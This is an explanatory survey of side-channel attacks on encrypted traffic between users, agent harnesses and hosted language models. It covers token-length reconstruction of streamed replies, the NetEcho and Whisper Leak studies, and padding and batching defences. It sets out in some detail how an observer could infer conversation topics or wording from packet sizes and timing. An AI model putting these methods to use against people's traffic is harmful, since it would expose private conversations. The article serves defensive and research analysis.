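# Side channels in the client-server traffic of cloud-hosted AI agents

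## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible when an agent runs in the cloud

A side channel leaks information through a system's behavior, such as the size and timing of its messages, rather than through the content it sends. The idea comes from cryptographic hardware. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) traces it to Paul Kocher's 1996 attack, which recovered secret keys by measuring how long encryption took, and to a 1999 follow-up that measured power consumption instead. Network traffic has side channels too. Encryption hides the text of a message, but anyone on its path can still record each packet's size, timing and direction. These details, usually together with the network addresses at both ends, are called traffic metadata.

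AI agents produce a lot of metadata. An agent is a program in which a language model plans, calls outside software, reads the results and repeats until it has finished a task. A chatbot answers a question with one reply, while an agent may exchange dozens of messages before it answers. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to two properties: agents handle many kinds of data (images, code, files) whose sizes vary widely, and they work in steps, each with its own delay. Agents add to an existing leak, since Microsoft has shown that packet sizes and timing can be enough to tell a chatbot conversation's topic. The paper understates that leak when it says chatbot traffic gives away little beyond the length and frequency of conversations.

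### One task on three links

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to compare three suppliers of cardboard boxes on price and delivery time. The harness, the software around the model, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a search engine. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that a single user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls. The buyer's request needs perhaps four, one to search and three to visit price lists, before the model writes its comparison.

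The messages travel on three links, which connect the user to the agent service, the harness to the model, and the agent to its tools and websites. According to a walkthrough published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Codex uses separate protocols for the first two.

Who can watch which link depends on where the harness runs. In a hosted service, the provider runs it. In the service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the provider also keeps the log of each session and supplies the sandbox, a walled-off environment where the model can run code. Calls to tool servers that use MCP, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools, go out through a proxy. Someone on the buyer's Wi-Fi sees only the link between the buyer and the service. The model traffic stays inside the provider's infrastructure, or runs between two cloud companies if the service rents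 its model from another company. Visits to the suppliers' websites leave from a data centre, so only someone on a network near that data centre or the websites can observe them.

Traffic on the user's connection can still reveal activity on the other two. Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the documentation for developers who build on the hosted service, describes separate events for the model's thinking, each tool call, each tool result, messages to the user and changes of status. The service sends these events to the client as the work proceeds. Encryption hides their text, but the start of a tool call and the arrival of its result can both produce visible traffic on the user's connection. A service that sent only the finished answer would produce far fewer of these signals.

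When the harness runs on the user's machine, as it does in the command-line version of Codex, the first link stays inside that machine. The traffic on the other two leaves through the user's internet connection, where the Wi-Fi operator and the internet provider can record it. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from agents of this kind. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searches the web, it produces mostly traffic to the model's servers, because the harness delegates the search to them. When it opens a particular web page, however, the user's machine looks up the site's address and downloads the page itself.

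Local harnesses also upload a growing prompt. Bolin explains that each new request in Codex repeats the entire earlier prompt and adds the latest output, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This design lets the provider reuse earlier computation and avoid storing the conversation. An observer on the link to the model can therefore see the requests grow during the task. When the agent runs in the cloud, a local observer cannot see this growth.

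### Why length survives encryption

Most of this traffic travels under TLS, or Transport Layer Security, the protocol that protects ordinary web browsing. TLS cuts data into records and encrypts each one. The header of a record stays readable and contains the record's length, which IETF's *RFC 9846* (2026), the current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines as a sum:

visible length = content + padding + 1 byte for the content type + the cipher's fixed addition

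The usual ciphers add a 16-byte authentication tag to each record. If the sender adds no padding, the visible length is the length of the content plus a constant. A record that contains the word "alternatively" is 12 bytes longer than one that contains "a", both before and after encryption. Unlike modern ciphers, older ones that worked in blocks rounded sizes up, often to a multiple of 16 bytes, which blurred such differences a little.

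Padding adds meaningless bytes to a message so that its size reveals less about its content. TLS 1.3 allows padding on every encrypted record but does not require it, and leaves the amount to the application. According to the standard, TLS is vulnerable to analysis of packet lengths and timing and has no specific defence against it. Software often doesn't support padding at all. For example, Linux's built-in TLS code did not support it for TLS 1.3 as of March 2026, according to a proposed patch that Kicinski (2026) discussed on the kernel's mailing list.

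Streaming makes this signal much finer. A language model produces text one token at a time, typically a word or part of a word, and most services send the text as it is produced so the user doesn't have to wait. A common format is server-sent events, in which the server keeps one connection open and sends short labelled messages over it. In Bolin's sample, "forty-" and "two!" arrive as separate events, each inside a wrapper of structured text. If the wrapper is always the same length, differences in packet size come from the words. Weiss and colleagues used such differences in 2024 to reconstruct parts of replies. The signal is coarser when a service groups several tokens into one event, and network software sometimes merges or splits events on its own.

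Addresses are even harder to conceal, because the network needs them to deliver traffic. The server's name has traditionally been readable in the first message of a TLS connection. In *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), the RFC Editor announced an extension that encrypts this name. The server's numeric address stays visible, as do the size and timing of everything sent afterward.

Liu and colleagues prove that a recording of encrypted traffic must contain some information about which of two activities took place if three conditions hold: the activities' traffic differs on average before encryption, encryption and the journey through the network distort that traffic by less than a certain bound, and the observer's position preserves some of the difference. They conclude that leakage is inevitable in systems that prioritize efficiency. Enough padding and delay would break the second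 condition, but would also use more bandwidth and increase waiting time. The theorem guarantees only that the leak is above zero, not that anyone can exploit it.

### The task as a list of numbers

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents a recording as a list of triples, F = {(tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)}, where tᵢ is the time of packet i since the start, sᵢ is its size and dᵢ is its direction. The table shows an invented trace for the box buyer, recorded on the link to a hosted agent. Real traffic is more complex because a long message fills several packets and acknowledgements travel in between.

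| Time (s) | Size (bytes) | Direction | Content, which the observer cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 390 | to service | "Compare these three suppliers" |
| 1.8 | 610 | to user | Plan |
| 2.3 | 240 | to user | Tool call: search |
| 3.9 | 1,420 | to user | Search results |
| 5.0 | 255 | to user | Tool call: first price list, needs approval |
| 8.6 | 180 | to service | User approves |
| 9.4 | 1,400 | to user | First price list |
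| 10.3 | 250 | to user | Tool call: second price list |
| 11.5 | 1,390 | to user | Second price list |
| 12.4 | 252 | to user | Tool call: third price list |
| 16.9 | 1,410 | to user | Third price list |
| 18.6 | 148 | to user | "Supplier" |
| 18.7 | 142 | to user | " B" |
| 18.8 | 143 | to user | " is" |

The observer can see the first three columns. Several small packets, each followed by a large one, suggest repeated tool use. The 4.5-second delay before the last large packet suggests a slow tool or website, and the run of small packets at the end looks like a streamed answer. None of this reveals that the subject is cardboard. To learn more, the observer needs earlier recordings of known tasks for comparison.

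Researchers often group packets into bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. The box buyer's trace has four bursts: the request, the service's messages from 1.8 to 5.0 seconds, the approval, and everything from 9.4 seconds on. A burst's duration is the time from its first packet to its last, so the second burst lasts 3.2 seconds. A fingerprint is a traffic pattern regular enough to identify a model, an agent or a task.

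### Four kinds of observer

Most studies assume a passive network observer, someone on the path who records encrypted traffic without changing or decrypting it. Microsoft's examples are a state actor at an internet provider, someone on the local network and someone on the same Wi-Fi router. Pouryousef and colleagues assume an observer who sees only the timing, size and direction of traffic, not the network addresses that a real internet provider would have. They also assume that the observer can tell exactly where each task starts and ends in the recording. This makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, because people run several programs at once. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists further difficulties for an employer looking for unauthorised agents. The employer needs a recording point on the path and classifiers trained for each agent and each provider, and the result is only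 a probable answer that does not identify a particular program or user.

Another customer on the same server may be able to learn about the buyer's prompts without access to the buyer's packets, by sending their own requests and timing the responses. Providers save work by storing computations and reusing them for prompts that begin with the same text. If customers share that store, an unusually quick response can mean that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. Microsoft credits Zheng and colleagues with demonstrating such a leak in 2024. A provider can prevent this leak by keeping customers' stores separate.

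TLS protects a request only in transit, so the operator of the tool server or website that receives it can read it in full. The first supplier's site receives the agent's request and can record when it arrived, but it does not receive the buyer's original question or any record of the visits to the two competitors. If the agent runs in the cloud, the site receives a data centre's address instead of the buyer's. A search engine receives more information than a single supplier does, since the agent's queries can reveal much of the plan.

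Anyone who holds the full logs can read the session directly and doesn't need a side channel. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session as a running record of every model call, tool call and result. The inspection page documented in Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* displays every raw event, along with costs and the typical duration of each tool's calls. If an administrator deletes the text from a log but keeps the times, token counts and costs, what remains resembles a network trace. It may be cleaner than one, because each entry still has a label for the type of event.

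### The methods' origin, and how studies keep score

The techniques for reading traces come from website fingerprinting, which identifies the pages people visit over encrypted connections. Liu and colleagues trace it to work by Hintz in 2002. The procedure has changed little since then. An attacker records many visits to known pages, trains a classifier on the recordings, and applies it to a stranger's traffic. Researchers have used it against Tor, a network that passes traffic through three relays to hide who is talking to whom. A draft from the IRTF, the Internet Research Task Force, lists further targets, including Netflix videos and encrypted lookups of site names. Studies of agents try to identify models, agents or tasks instead of web pages. Of the 13 methods that Li and colleagues tested on agent traffic, eight came from website fingerprinting.

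Research on website fingerprinting also gives reason for caution about test design. In a closed-world test, every case belongs to a known list of candidates, so the classifier only has to choose among them. An open-world test also includes cases from outside the list, which the classifier should reject. Liu and colleagues cite accuracies of 91% to 95% for website fingerprinting in closed-world tests, but Pouryousef and colleagues point to later studies of real traffic in which laboratory performance did not carry over directly. The benchmark from Pouryousef and colleagues is itself closed-world, while Zhang and colleagues run both kinds of test.

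Plain accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier labels correctly, can mislead. The test set of Li and colleagues contains 189 harmless agent runs and 20 malicious ones, so a detector that labels everything harmless is right 90.4% of the time and useless. Imagine a better detector that flags ten runs, eight of them rightly. Its accuracy is 93.3%, barely higher. Other measures separate the two more clearly:

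- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct: 8 of 10, or 0.80.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the detector finds: 8 of 20, or 0.40.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.53. It is low whenever either part is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes.
- Balanced accuracy is the average recall over all classes. The detector finds 40% of the malicious runs and correctly passes 187 of the 189 harmless ones, which gives 0.69. The useless detector gets 0.50. With ten equally treated classes, blind guessing gets 0.10.

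Another measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Most detectors give each case a score, and the user chooses the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold finds more true cases and usually brings more false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and, for random guessing, about the share of true cases in the data, which is roughly 0.10 in the test set of Li and colleagues.

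A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how rare the target is. If a detector catches every conversation on a forbidden topic and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 99% of its alarms are correct when half of all conversations are on that topic. Microsoft's surveillance scenario used a ratio of one such conversation in 10,000. At that ratio, the same detector raises about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

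## Token lengths in streamed replies, and the padding providers added

In early 2024, many AI assistants sent each token to the user in a separate message, without padding. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used the sizes of those messages to infer the topics of encrypted replies, and sometimes their exact words. Most of the companies they warned changed their services within a month. They studied chatbots, but agents stream text in the same way, and the fixes cover only some of the network connections that an agent uses.

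### How lengths narrow down a sentence

Suppose a reply contains the sentence "She has a rash." A token usually includes the space before its word, so the five tokens have lengths of 3, 4, 2, 5 and 1, the last for the full stop. These lengths rule out "She has a fever.", whose fourth token is one character longer, but they fit both "She has a cold." and "You are a hero." Weiss and colleagues count at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence missing one noun of each length has almost 800,000 completions.

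Some services sent the whole reply so far with every new token. This still revealed the token lengths, because each message was longer than the one before by exactly the length of the new token.

Context removes many of the candidates. If the previous sentence was about skin cream, "rash" is a much better guess than "hero". Assistants also repeat stock phrases. GPT-4 often opened a recipe or a list of travel tips with the same few words, and an observer who has read thousands of its replies can recognise the pattern of lengths. The researchers therefore treated the problem as translation. They trained one language model to turn the lengths at the start of a reply into English, and a second to translate each later sentence, using the guess at the previous one as context.

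For training, they used the first replies to about 570,000 general questions in UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues. They set aside 10,000 replies for testing and removed test questions that closely resembled training questions.

### How much they recovered

The main score was cosine similarity, which compares the meanings of two texts and reaches 1 when they match. A reconstruction counted as a success if it scored above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose after 100 people judged whether 50 reconstructed sentences captured the content or topic of the originals. The table shows the results for GPT-4 under ideal conditions, with every token length known. A segment is roughly a sentence.

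| Part of the reply | Topic inferred (similarity above 0.5) | Close reconstruction (above 0.9) | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| First five segments | 38.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that the attack reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, but these figures cover only the first segment of each response. For whole responses, the figures are 9% and 38%. First segments are easier to reconstruct because they contain more stock phrases. They are also the most revealing part of a response because they often restate the question.

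The 0.5 threshold is lenient. In one reconstruction that counted as a success, the original sentence was about how alcohol can harm liver function, but the reconstruction was about how it can harm sleep patterns. In another, foods recommended for mental focus became foods recommended for weight loss. An observer would have learned that the user asked about alcohol or food, but would have been wrong about the user's problem.

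The attack also depended on how closely its training data matched the assistant's replies. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about topics missing from the training data, the success rate on first segments fell from 53% to 28%. When they trained on ordinary web text instead of assistant replies, it fell to 5%. A model trained on GPT-4's replies also worked on Microsoft's Copilot, with a success rate of 41% when Copilot sent tokens one at a time. Copilot ran on GPT-4 too, which makes this result less surprising.

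In recorded traffic from live services, ChatGPT in the browser sometimes sent several tokens together, depending on the time of day, which lowered the success rate only from 38% to 36%. OpenAI's API, which other software uses to access the company's models, always sent tokens in pairs. The success rate there was 18%, so pairing tokens reduced the leak but did not stop it.

### Who was affected, and what they changed

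Weiss and colleagues listed ten services from eight companies as vulnerable:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT, its marketplace of custom assistants and its API
- Microsoft's Copilot
- Anthropic's Claude
- Assistants from Notion, Writesonic, ClickUp, TextCortex and CKSource

They marked Quora's Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI as possibly vulnerable. They also examined Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, but did not mark either as vulnerable.

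The researchers began warning the companies on February 1, 2024, and published the attack on March 14. According to their paper, the companies acknowledged the problem and patched their systems within the first month, except for Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic, which did not answer repeated messages over six weeks. Microsoft patched its system and formally recognised the researchers through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws. The paper does not describe how Microsoft fixed the problem.

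Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies and relays traffic to outside providers, published its method in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. The method adds a field to every streamed message and fills it with a random number of characters. In Cloudflare's sample output, " a" comes with 29 characters of padding and " southern" with two, so the shorter word produces the larger message. Software that receives the stream can ignore the extra field, so Cloudflare could protect its customers without asking them to change anything.

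Cloudflare had first tried to reproduce the attack. The researchers' examples worked, but accuracy "varied immensely" with other replies and models. The company also pointed out that an observer cannot check a reconstruction against the original, and so cannot tell a nearly perfect sentence from one in which only the conjunctions are right. It still considered the risk serious enough to fix. Its post gives the headline results as 29% and 55%, slightly higher than in the published paper.

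Cloudflare applied the padding to models it runs itself and to AI Gateway, its relay service. The gateway pads replies after it receives them from a provider such as OpenAI, so it cannot change the traffic between that provider and the gateway. Its padding still leaves a separate message for each token, so the number and timing of messages remain visible.

### What the documentation says about defaults

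OpenAI pads streamed replies with an "obfuscation" field. *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, describes the field as random characters that make message sizes more uniform to defend against side-channel attacks. In the late 2025 version, the field is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

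This default matters for agents because the model's streamed output includes more than the final answer. OpenAI's developer guide *streaming responses* lists separate events for pieces of ordinary text, tool-call arguments and code. If the box buyer's harness streams a search request, for example, the query can arrive a few characters at a time. According to the Java library's documentation, the padding applies to "streaming delta events", the general name for such pieces.

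The documentation is less clear about what happens today. As of November 2026, the streaming guide does not mention obfuscation or padding. The Java documentation covers the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces and the one it recommends for streaming. For the older one, OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events* does not list obfuscation among the fields in each streamed message as of August 2026. An unlisted field may still be present in the traffic, so a developer who relies on it should inspect the stream.

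At least one other company, Russia's Yandex, has adopted the option's name. Its API reference page *Create a request* lists the option and sets it to "true" in an example, but this doesn't establish that it is on by default. A survey of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek traffic from October 2025 provides more direct evidence for those three.

### Protection that stops before it reaches the user

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI applications sent their replies after the first round of fixes. It sorted the applications into seven deployment scenarios and found padding or grouping in six, though the protection did not always extend to the user.

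The chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves were the best protected. They combined grouping with padding, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. Claude was among them even though Anthropic had not answered the warnings in 2024. The researchers considered this combination the only full defence among the seven and reported no attack results for it.

In the other six scenarios, they tried to identify the topic of a conversation from its traffic. They built one set of questions from medical records and another from contract clauses, each with ten topics, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

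| Service tested | Protection | Medical topics identified | Legal topics identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | Grouping between provider and application only | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on a self-hosted model | Padding between model and application only | 91.6% | 89.6% |
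| API of a self-hosted model | Varying number of tokens per packet | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The two chatbots built on someone else's model lose the provider's protection. The provider pads or groups its messages, but the application unpacks them and sends the text to its own user one token at a time. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi sees only this second, unprotected stream. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that popular software for building chat interfaces did not support padding, so developers would have had to add it themselves.

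A hosted agent has the same structure. If the box buyer uses a purchasing agent whose maker uses a model from OpenAI, OpenAI's padding protects the link between the harness and the model. The buyer's connection to the agent is protected only if the agent's maker pads it too. If the harness runs on the buyer's machine instead, the provider's padding covers the model traffic that a local observer can record.

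### What remained visible

Two kinds of information remained in the six scenarios. One was the length of the text in each message or group of messages, the signal Weiss and colleagues used. The other was the number of tokens that arrived together.

The number of tokens that arrive together can depend on the content because of how some services speed up their models. In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives in larger groups. DeepSeek's models use a related technique that predicts several tokens at a time. In DeepSeek's traffic, groups of three tokens often marked the start of a new line or section.

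These group sizes alone identified 73% of medical topics and 54% of legal ones for DeepSeek's API, but only 11% and 10% for GPT-4o's. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues simulated padding, accuracy fell to about these levels. Padding would therefore have defeated their classifier on GPT-4o's API but left much of the leak in DeepSeek's. A provider whose model produces text in uneven groups has to hide the grouping as well as the token lengths.

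The researchers also simulated dummy packets by inserting copies of real ones at random places. With 20% more packets, accuracy stayed above 77% in five of six tests and fell to 30% in the sixth. Doubling the number of packets reduced accuracy to between 12% and 39%. The researchers do not say whether they retrained the classifier on the altered traffic. An observer who retrained it might recover some of the lost accuracy.

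The result for GPT-4o's API does not show whether OpenAI's obfuscation field works. Zhang, Wu and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad an API, but OpenAI's documentation from about the same time contradicts this. They did not report a test with the field switched on and off. They captured packets for some of their traffic records but rebuilt others from the text of the replies, and the rebuilt records could omit padding that a real observer would have faced.

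### Recovering whole conversations, and what it required

Weiss and colleagues tried to reconstruct only the assistant's replies. A later system, NetEcho, also tries to reconstruct the user's prompt, which usually travels in a single message and so has no sequence of token lengths to exploit. NetEcho searches a collection of the observer's own recorded conversations for those with the most similar traffic. A language model then drafts a reply that fits both these examples and the observed lengths, and a second model generates a question that could have produced it. NetEcho sends these guesses to the same service and uses the resulting traffic to improve them.

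The researchers tested NetEcho on 100 conversations from each question set in each of the six scenarios. They report an average success rate of 95%, ranging from 79% in the worst test to 100% in several others. Success meant a similarity of at least 50%, as in the 2024 study, but averaged over the prompt and the reply.

That criterion is a poor measure of how much NetEcho recovered, because the examples retrieved from the observer's collection could meet it before any reconstruction. The medical prompts all had a similar format, listing a patient's symptoms and asking which of several diseases fitted best, so the retrieved examples already had an average similarity in meaning of 0.94 to the real prompts. The legal prompts were more varied, but the starting similarity was still 0.47 for the prompts and 0.84 for the replies, which averaged together would pass the 50% mark.

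A stricter measure compares the texts character by character, with 1 for an exact match. On this measure, the retrieved legal replies scored 0.42 on average, and NetEcho's reconstructions scored between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the service. The researchers got the 0.94 when they reconstructed the text with the same model the service had used to write it. For GPT-4o's API, where they had to use a different model, the score was 0.49. Scores for legal prompts rose from 0.31 to between 0.44 and 0.47. NetEcho can recover a good deal of wording under favourable conditions, but the 95% figure doesn't mean that it recovered 95% of conversations word for word.

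The attack also took considerable preparation. The observer had to know which model and application the user was talking to, have access to the same application, and collect thousands of conversations on the same kinds of subjects. The researchers collected about 5,000 from GPT-4o and 10,000 from DeepSeek. The cost was modest, at about $55 in fees for 1,200 reconstructed conversations, and the computing took some 150 hours on graphics processors. Longer replies were harder to reconstruct, because an early error could lead to errors in everything after it.

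A larger test used 80,000 recorded conversations on 100 legal topics, some far more common than others. Collecting the conversations cost $1,000. The classifier still identified the right topic 92% of the time for the chatbot built on a GPT model and 80% of the time for GPT-4o's API. This test was also closed-world, so it does not show how often NetEcho would mistake a conversation about something else for a legal question.

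## Whisper Leak: conversation topics from packet sizes and timing

NetEcho's classifier chose among topics on a fixed list, whereas a censor needs to find the few conversations about one forbidden subject among many about other things. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing are enough to do this, even when a service sends several tokens at once. Their classifiers scored how likely each encrypted reply was to be about the chosen subject, without trying to recover its text.

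### One question asked a hundred ways

The subject was whether money laundering is legal. A language model wrote 100 versions of the question, including "Is money laundering unlawful?" and "Is it a no-no to launder money?", and the researchers sent each version to every model 100 times. For the background, they sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, on topics such as rainbows and plant cells, once each, for a total of up to 21,716 conversations per model. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald said a cloud machine took about a week to collect one model's data.

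Providers reuse stored results from earlier requests, which can speed up replies to repeated questions. The classifier could therefore have learned to detect fast replies instead of the subject, money laundering. To prevent this, the researchers inserted extra spaces at random places in every question, so that no two requests were identical. They also kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training and used only those to test whether the classifier could recognise the subject. They repeated the split five times and reported the median score.

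However, the 20 versions closely resemble the other 80. "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Is money laundering a crime?" will get much the same answer, so the study mainly shows that an observer can recognise a reworded question. A conversation about how a shell company hides its owner might produce quite different traffic. McDonald and Bar Or note that they did not explore a larger set of related questions.

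The background questions were also fairly easy to tell apart from the target topic, since few questions on Quora resemble one about financial crime. Questions about tax evasion or fraud law would have been a harder test. Bar Or said on the podcast that he had informally tried questions about money and about laundering machines, and that the classifier did not flag them, but he gave no figures.

### Which services leaked most

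The researchers trained three types of classifier on each model's traffic, using packet sizes alone, timing alone and both together. The table shows the best result for each model, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Nearly half the conversations were about money laundering, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Host and models | Number of models | Best AUPRC | Estimated tokens per message |
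|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100% | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | 1 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | 1 |
| Groq (Llama models) | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | 1 |
| Lambda (Llama models) | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | 1 |
| Microsoft (DeepSeek R1) | 1 | 99.9% | 1 |
| Microsoft (OpenAI models) | 4 | 89.7–93.4% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | 6 |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | 18–56 |
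| Microsoft (Phi-3.5) | 1 | 76.9% | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | 1–2.2 |

The paper's text puts 17 of the 28 models above 98%. Its own results show 13 at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%.

Alibaba's models are the clearest evidence that grouping tokens is not enough to stop the attack. They sent about half a sentence at a time, and McDonald said he had thought the attack might fail on them, but it worked. Amazon's Nova Pro sent single tokens, yet it was among the hardest models to classify. The researchers suggest that architecture or heavier grouping may explain some models' low scores, but grouping cannot explain Nova Pro's.

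The scores depend on the host as well as the model. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's own service and 93.4% on Microsoft's. For GPT-4.1 mini, the scores were 98.0% and 89.7%. Both companies sent about one token per message, so the difference must have come from something else in how they delivered the text.

Packet sizes were more informative than timing in the services that leaked most. For Mistral Large, sizes alone scored 100% after rounding, while timing alone scored 64%. Timing mattered more for some services that grouped tokens. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, sizes and timing each scored about 80% alone and 91% together. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, timing did better than sizes, at 83% against 79%. Bar Or said he was surprised by how powerful the combination was and that this held for all models, but the results don't support that for models such as Mistral Large, where timing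 couldn't improve on the score from sizes alone.

McDonald said that in live trials the classifier often recognised the subject before the reply had finished, so a typical length for answers about money laundering could not fully explain the leak. More varied replies did not clearly reduce the leak. The researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, for GPT-4o on Microsoft's service. Higher temperatures lowered the classifier's score slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

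### Finding one conversation in 10,000

On a real network, far fewer than half of all conversations would be about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to the ratio in Microsoft's surveillance scenario, which has 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic.

Suppose an internet provider records a million conversations with OpenAI's o1-mini, about 100 of them on money laundering, and sets the classifier to catch half of those 100. The paper does not state the false-alarm rate at that setting, but its percentages are consistent with one false alarm among 2,343 background conversations, a fifth of the background set. At that rate, the classifier would raise about 427 false alarms alongside 50 correct ones, so only 10.5% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

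A stricter setting catches only 20 of the 100, but it produced no false alarms in the experiment. The paper reports this as 100% precision at 20% recall.

| Setting | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: half of target conversations caught | 50 | 427 | 10.5% |
| Strict: a fifth caught, no false alarms | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Strict, if the true false-alarm rate is 3 in 2,343 | 20 | 1,280 | 1.5% |

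The last row shows how fragile the projection is. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding no false alarms in 2,343 conversations is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about three in 2,343. At that rate, more than 98% of the alarms would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and advise a conservative reading, though they take the similar results across many models as a sign that the risk is real. Microsoft told the public that an observer could work with "no false alarms" and added further down that the precision figures were projections.

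The projections also vary greatly between models:

- For 17 models, precision was 100% at 20% recall. Eight of them kept it at 50% recall.
- For three models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 100% at 5% recall but fell to 4% or less at 10%.
- For the other eight, it was never above 2.3%, even at 5% recall. For Amazon's models it was about 0.1%, or roughly a thousand false alarms for each correct one.

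If the 100% figure holds, someone who asks a forbidden question once has an 80 to 95% chance of escaping notice. The observer can treat an alarm as near-proof but can't conclude anything from the lack of one. Over ten conversations on the subject, the chance of at least one alarm would be 40% at 5% recall and 89% at 20% recall, if each conversation carried the same independent risk. In practice, the risks are probably not independent, since some people's phrasing will be consistently easier to recognise.

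### Conditions outside the experiment

McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could do. One reason is that all three types of classifier improved as the training set grew, in a test using 121,111 recordings of GPT-4o on Microsoft's service. They also expect conversations with several turns to reveal more than the single questions they tested.

The researchers concede that network noise and the variety of real traffic could weaken the attack. Since other factors could strengthen it, "lower bound" is too strong a description of their results. The experiment also left out some of the work an attacker would have to do. Bar Or said an attacker might need to train a separate classifier for each model because the models behave so differently. Presumably, an attacker might also need to retrain a classifier when a provider replaces a model or changes how it sends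 text.

Whisper Leak did not test most of what happens in an agent session. Its classifier learned from single answers, but a session with the box-buying agent contains many model replies, mixed with tool results and pauses. The additional traffic might reveal the subject sooner, or it might obscure the pattern that the classifier learned.

### What three defences achieved

The researchers tested random padding, token batching and packet injection as defences. All the figures below are for GPT-4o mini, which the researchers chose because it was highly vulnerable and the defences worked poorly on it. The figures therefore describe a bad case.

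| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Live traffic from Microsoft's service |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulation on OpenAI traffic |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulation on OpenAI traffic |

OpenAI and Microsoft add random padding through the "obfuscation" field. Like Cloudflare's padding, it leaves the number and timing of messages visible. The random padding lengths also partly average out over a long reply, so passages with more text still tend to produce more bytes. The researchers think the remaining signal comes from timing and these cumulative sizes.

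Microsoft nevertheless considers the risk on its Azure cloud service no longer practical. It could be right even though padded traffic still scored 92.9%, because a modest drop in AUPRC can greatly reduce precision when the target is rare. Without padding, GPT-4o on Azure scored 90.1%, and its projected precision at 5% recall was only 1.1%. But GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% without padding in the main experiment, only slightly above the later padded score, and its projected precision at 5% recall was 100%. The paper includes no 10,000-to-1 projection for padded traffic, which would be the relevant evidence, so for now the claim rests on Microsoft's assessment of its own service.

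In the simulation, batching five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models. The researchers do not know why GPT-4o mini was an exception. A batch still reveals the combined length of its tokens, and a sequence of these totals can track the text closely enough to identify it. Alibaba's real service used batches almost as large as those in the simulation and remained highly exposed, so a provider would have to test batching on its own traffic before relying on it.

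Packet injection adds dummy messages of realistic sizes at random times. It does not delay the real text, but the service sends two to three times as much data. The original messages keep their sizes and order, so their pattern is still present among the dummy messages. For a classifier that used only sizes, injection cut the score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% but left the score for Gemini 1.5 Flash at about 81%.

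On the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, McDonald recommended combining padding with batches of about ten tokens. He argued that models now write so fast that users would not notice the batching. Whisper Leak does not test this combination, although Zhang and colleagues considered padding with grouping the only full defence in their NetEcho survey.

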